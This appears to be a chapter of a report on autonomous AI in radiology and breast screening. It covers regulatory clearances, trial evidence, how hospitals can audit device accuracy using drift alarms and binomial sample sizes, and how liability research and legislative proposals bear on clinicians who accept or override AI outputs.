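In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European certificate for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that it classifies as free of abnormalities and leaves the others to radiologists. Newer products do not necessarily report scans on their own. In June 2026, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc software that would draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). That status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit Aidoc to sell the product.

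In September 2026, Vara announced a European certificate for breast-screening software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, calls it the first such clearance in the world. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must read every scan that the software does not classify as clearly normal. Vara credits the certificate largely to the monitoring system around the model, a system that Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026) names as ATMON.

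Constantin points out that Vara's best-known study tested a different use of the software from the certified one. The calculation in PRAIM is closer to the certified use but doesn't test it directly. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI and radiologists read the same mammograms, provides other evidence. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), while AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09).

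When an autonomous device wrongly clears a patient, nobody at the hospital is in a position to notice. Radiologists would have found some of the missed cancers, as they did in 20 of PRAIM's tagged scans. Supporters of autonomous use can reply that reading those tagged scans also led to 1,885 recalls of women who were not diagnosed with cancer, and took time that radiologists could have spent on harder scans. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is partly for the women being screened to decide. It also depends on the device staying as accurate as it was when the regulator approved it.

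### People oversee the system

Individual clinicians may not notice when a device's performance declines, as in the heart-sound experiment. A hospital can therefore assign someone to monitor the device across all its cases, alongside any of the other arrangements.

A hospital can spot some warning signs without knowing the right diagnoses. Vara's software was set to tag about 60% of scans as normal and to trigger the safety net on 1.5%. If the share of normal tags jumped to 75% in a week, a drift alarm could alert the hospital and the manufacturer. The cause might be a new scanner, a software update or a younger group of patients, so somebody has to investigate. Accuracy can also fall without changing these percentages, if the device starts to miss some cancers and raise an equal number of false alarms.

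*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why a hospital needs such checks from the first day. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored NHS scans, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it live on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The live cases differed enough from the stored scans that the researchers had to reset the AI's threshold.

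A hospital can also test the device with seeded cases, which are past scans with a known diagnosis. These quickly show whether an update has changed the device's answers. They are less useful for detecting a scanner fault, because the images were not taken on the scanner that day. If the hospital also shows seeded cases to clinicians, it can measure how often they accept wrong outputs, but it must keep those cases out of real patients' records.

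The most direct check is to audit a random sample of real cases. Suppose a device is normally wrong on 2% of cases and the hospital wants to know if this has risen to 4%. The number of wrong outputs in the sample follows a binomial distribution, provided that:

- the hospital picks cases at random, and one error does not make another more likely
- the normal rate really is 2%, and the rate stays constant during the audit
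- the auditors know the right answer for every case
- the hospital accepts a false alarm in no more than 5% of audits

The hospital chooses the lowest alarm level that meets the last condition. The table shows how likely the audit is to detect a true rate of 4%.

| Cases audited | Alarm at this many wrong outputs | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 21% |
| 200 | 8 | 55% |
| 425 | 14 | 80% |
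| 620 | 19 | 90% |

In 425 cases, the hospital would expect 8.5 wrong outputs at the normal rate and 17 at twice that rate. A committee that reviewed 100 cases a quarter would miss a doubling of the error rate about four times in five, so it would learn very little from finding nothing alarming.

Collecting enough cases also takes time. If the hospital uses the device on 50 cases a day and audits one in ten, it needs 85 days to collect 425 cases, and the higher error rate would produce about 85 extra wrong outputs in that time. Auditing more cases each day would shorten the delay but take more staff time. Repeating the audit also makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that ran 12 separate audits a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of at least one.

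The third condition is the hardest to meet when the device is more accurate than the staff. Suppose the auditor is wrong on 5% of cases, independently of the device, and counts every disagreement as a device error. A rise in the device's true error rate from 2% to 4% would then appear as a rise from 6.8% to 8.6%, and the hospital would need about 1,300 cases instead of 425 to detect it. Auditors therefore need biopsy results, later scans or an expert panel wherever possible.

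Random audits are also a poor way to detect rare errors. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found about 13 cancers in every 100,000 scans tagged normal. To detect a doubling of that rate with the same reliability, a screening programme would have to check roughly 70,000 such scans. Linking the device's outputs to cancer registries and investigating every interval cancer would work better, though those results take years to arrive.

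An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it, so a hospital could decide in advance that 14 wrong outputs in an audit would trigger an investigation and 20 would suspend the device, and name the person with the authority to suspend it. The hospital would also need a plan for working without the device. For example, a breast screening programme that had halved its reading staff could not return to double reading immediately, especially if the remaining readers had lost some of their skill.

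Relying on audits means accepting that some patients will be harmed by errors, such as missed cancers, that a clinician might have caught. But clinicians who check every case also miss cancers, and without an audit the hospital would not know which arrangement misses more. An audit can also show whether clinicians' overrides help, so it is useful even where clinicians still decide every case.

### How jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

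Clinicians' choices also depend on what they think will happen in court. In a June 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this with simulated malpractice cases. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which participants considered two cases where a radiologist missed a condition on a CT scan. One patient had a brain bleed and suffered irreversible brain damage, and the other died of lung cancer. When AI had flagged the condition, participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also missed it. Bernstein said that missing something the AI had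 found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved.

Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This makes sense, because rejecting an alert is more reasonable when most alerts are false. In PRAIM, 2,233 alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists may have wrongly rejected some of the others, but a juror who heard only that a radiologist ignored an alert and the patient died would not know that radiologists have to reject many alerts to avoid recalling healthy women.

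Other experiments have looked at treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added people in Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctor gave a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

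| Dose given | AI's advice | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Laypeople in both countries rated the doctor lower for disagreeing with the AI, even though the doctor gave the same standard care (first two rows). The drop was 0.42 points in the US and 0.30 in Germany. German doctors showed no significant difference here, but they rated a nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it, matching their rating of standard care.

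Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. The result is less reassuring for automation bias, because participants judged doctors who followed the AI's advice more leniently than doctors who rejected it, even though the patient was harmed in every version.

The differences are modest, and all the averages are above the midpoint of the scale. Participants read a short description of a single cancer case and heard from no lawyers or witnesses. The German doctors came from academic hospitals and may not resemble the experts courts appoint. Neither research team could study many real verdicts, because few medical AI cases have reached a decision.

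### How liability could encourage acceptance

Suppose AI flags a spot on a scan and the radiologist is fairly sure it is harmless. If she dismisses the flag and the spot turns out to be cancer, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the software found it. Ordering another scan that proves unnecessary is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Bernstein worries that doctors will therefore practise more "defensive medicine", ordering tests mainly to protect themselves.

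When the AI calls a scan normal, a radiologist who disagrees can recall the patient at little legal risk. But if she accepts the result and it is wrong, jurors may treat her more leniently because the AI missed the cancer too. Liability could therefore push radiologists to accept false alarms while doing less to discourage them from accepting "normal" results that miss cancer.

Legal liability could undermine audits of automation bias. Records of clinicians' first opinions help a hospital measure this bias, but they would also be useful to a patient's lawyer. Clinicians who feared being sued might change their first opinion to match the device's or avoid recording one.

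Bettelheim reports a later study by Bernstein's group in which double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. This would give doctors a reason to review results carefully, if they have time. But double-checking could reduce their legal risk even if it doesn't make their decisions more accurate.

### Proposals to move liability

Researchers at Johns Hopkins wrote in a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it or the regulators. They thought this was because people see the human operator as in control of the technology.

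In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Its members would benefit from the liability protection, just as the provider groups lobbying the FDA would benefit from the change they seek.

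Shielding clinicians from all liability would go too far, because it would protect a doctor who accepted an obviously wrong output without looking at the scan, and would leave patients without compensation if the manufacturer also avoided liability. A narrower law could protect clinicians who followed the hospital's oversight procedure, whether they accepted the output or overrode it for a recorded reason. That would reduce the pressure to agree with the device while keeping the reason to check it.

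Making manufacturers pay would give them a stronger reason to find and fix errors. They might also make their devices more sensitive, as a form of the defensive medicine that Bernstein describes, because a missed cancer is more likely to end in a lawsuit than a false alarm. Higher sensitivity would have the drawbacks that Alberdi and colleagues described.

Hospitals are the natural party to bear liability for how staff use a device, since they set workloads, choose how to oversee the device and can run audits. Under enterprise liability, the hospital would be liable for the whole process, so a patient would not have to prove whether the software or the radiologist was at fault. A small clinic might not be able to bear that risk, particularly if the manufacturer did not share performance data. The clinic would need insurance, or a contract that made the manufacturer pay for defects in the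 product.

A more radical proposal would treat the company operating the AI as a healthcare provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill for US states from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. A state would license companies to diagnose, treat or prescribe through AI, sometimes without a human supervising each case. The company would have a provider–patient relationship with those who relied on its service. It would first get a two-year provisional licence, and to progress beyond that, its AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

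The bill would at least make clear whom a patient could hold responsible. Its safeguards are weaker than those for Vara's software, because the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement if the state did not decide within 90 days. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* sets out its opposing policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. States that adopt that policy will still have to decide who compensates a patient when an autonomous device is wrong and no clinician has seen the case.
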